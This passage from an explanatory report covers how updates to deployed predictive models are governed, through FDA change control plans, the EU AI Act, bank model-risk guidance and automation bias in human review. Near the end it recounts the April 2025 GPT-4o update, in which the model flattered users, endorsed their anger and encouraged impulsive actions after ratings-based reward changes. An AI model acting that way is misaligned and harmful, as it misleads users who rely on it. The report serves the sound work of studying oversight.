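The separate alarm is useful because rejecting a bad update doesn't make the current version safe. In round 10, the hospital would have had no version it could trust, and staff would have needed to know immediately.

The results also show why people should test such rules before relying on them. In round 7 the program referred the update for clinical review because sensitivity was 2.1 percentage points below the original model's, more than the 1.5 the rule allowed. In round 8 sensitivity was 2.6 points below, yet the program approved the update. Either another condition took precedence or the program didn't apply the rule consistently. A hospital would have to find out which before letting the program release updates.

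A fixed test set may also lead the program to reject a correct update. If treatment improves and patients' risks fall, an update that correctly lowers the scores will look worse when tested on earlier patients. Afdideh and colleagues check for drift only in the inputs and leave changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes to future work. The invented hospital should therefore test updates on recent patients as well as earlier ones.

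### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the idea of fixed bounds to medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without asking again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

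- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, and what result counts as a pass.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the release procedures should include criteria for rolling back an update. The plan must also state whether each change is automatic or manual, and whether it applies to every copy of the device or only to a particular hospital or patient. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan is, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device.

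The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance defines an automatic change as one that software implements, and a manual change as one with steps that require human input, action, review or decision-making, so a change is manual even if a person only presses a button to release it. The FDA was willing to consider plans for automatic changes, and advised manufacturers to set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of those changes. In the FDA's 2025 webinar *Final Guidance*, officials confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously, and strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss automatic changes with the agency before applying.

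The 2024 version gives an example of how narrow an authorised change can be. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin. After retraining the model, the manufacturer finds that it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise or release the model for this new use under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

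The same version recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest one. If updates were compared only with the latest version, and each could be one percentage point less sensitive, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without failing a test. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failed test should record the failure and not release the update.

Repeated testing creates another problem, which the FDA raises as a question for manufacturers. If developers reuse the same test data many times, they learn which changes pass. Even with new data each time, a test that wrongly passes 5% of bad updates has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 bad updates. Software that proposes an update every week could produce 20 bad updates in five months, so it needs fresh test cases and a stricter standard than software updated yearly.

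#### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 83% of the plans had a publicly reported modification protocol and 72% had an impact assessment. Outsiders therefore can't always tell what a manufacturer may change or how it must test the result.

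Eglovitch's article doesn't mention whether any of the 43 plans allows automatic updates. Afdideh and colleagues write that devices on the market are generally locked, and that even changes within an authorised plan require controlled validation. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The manufacturer retrained a locked model under its plan, and the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. US rules permit automatic updates in principle, but none of these sources identifies an authorised device that makes them.

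The invented hospital might not need the FDA's permission. US law excludes administrative software from the definition of a medical device, along with some tools that advise clinicians and let them review the basis for the advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A hospital whose readmission model falls under one of these exclusions has to write its own rules for approving updates.

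### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many medical devices and most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk uses of AI. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before its provider can sell it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment. A provider could therefore define a range of automatic updates before sale, as in the United States.

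The Act doesn't specify how much detail the description of these changes needs, so a provider that writes "the software may recalibrate the model" can't be sure this is enough. Giving a formula, a limit and a test would make a much stronger case. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would introduce change control plans, but only for changes that manufacturers can foresee when they apply.

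Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also mitigate any feedback loops that remain. This clearly covers the software that sends patrols to a district and then learns from the crimes they record. It probably also covers a readmission score that becomes too low because the nurse's calls prevented readmissions. The article doesn't prescribe a remedy, but retraining on a holdout group would be a natural one.

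Under the Act as adopted, the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, medical devices in December 2026 are subject to the Medical Device Regulation but not yet to the high-risk rules.

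### Independent challenge in US banks

US bank regulators describe how a bank should supervise its own models instead of approving a range of changes in advance. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to be heard. An analyst whose bonus depends on releasing a new credit model lacks the independence, and a junior reviewer whom managers can ignore lacks the standing.

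The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If errors keep exceeding the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Validation normally comes before first use. If the model is needed too urgently for that, the bank should tell users about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The invented hospital could treat an emergency correction the same way.

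How closely a bank checks a model should depend on what the bank uses the model for and how much money depends on its output. Minor models can then get light checks, which leaves experts more time for the important ones. But even a small update to an important model can have large effects. For example, raising every predicted default rate by a tenth could lead a large lender to reject thousands of applicants.

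SR 26-2 isn't binding, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks have to choose their own controls for these systems. The principles apply to other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults, but not to a language model that drafts the explanation to the customer.

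### When people approve without checking

All these arrangements rely on people to judge the larger changes, and people can approve something without examining it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at Cigna, a US health insurer, identified claims that didn't match the company's criteria, and Cigna's doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors can't have medically reviewed each claim.

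Reviewers who do look can still be swayed by what the software proposes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

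Both cases concern decisions about individual patients, not updates to a model. A committee reviewing an update has more time but is in a similar position, because software has prepared the proposal, the figures look good, and approving it takes less effort than objecting. Reviewers who look after 200 models may also run out of time and start to approve updates without reading them. Letting software make small changes within limits can therefore improve human review by leaving fewer updates to read.

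### An update that passed its tests

Even a careful review can lead to the wrong decision if the tests leave something out. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

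People managed this update from start to finish. OpenAI's staff ran automated tests, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small share of users for comparison with the old version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk before. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the impressions of a few testers and released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

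The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. People can like an answer because it agrees with them, so the ratings favoured agreeable answers. The trial with users had the same weakness because it also relied on what users liked. A second test adds little if it shares the first one's fault, as with the hospital whose test data have lost the same returns as its training data. The FDA's request to assess changes in combination is meant to catch this kind of interaction, but an assessment will miss effects that nobody thinks to measure.

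Rollback worked better than approval in this case. OpenAI had kept the previous version and could restore it within days, partly because many users noticed the sycophancy. Users of a risk score have no such sign when it is too low. The nurse doesn't know which of the patients she didn't call would have stayed out of hospital if she had, so the hospital can't rely on complaints to detect a bad update.

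OpenAI said it would in future treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good. The hypothetical hospital could similarly let any committee member delay an update by giving a specific concern in writing. The update would then wait until somebody had tested that concern. To prevent endless delay, the medical director would decide after a fixed time whether the update should go ahead, and record the reasons. Emergency corrections would go ahead during testing, but with an expiry date.

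The hospital can also test whether its reviewers catch faulty updates. A few times a year, an analyst could submit an update with a deliberate fault, such as a weight with the wrong sign or test data that lack one ward's returns. The analyst should first make sure that the software can't release the update. If the committee approves most of these updates, its approval offers patients little protection, and the hospital should give it fewer updates to review, better information or different members.
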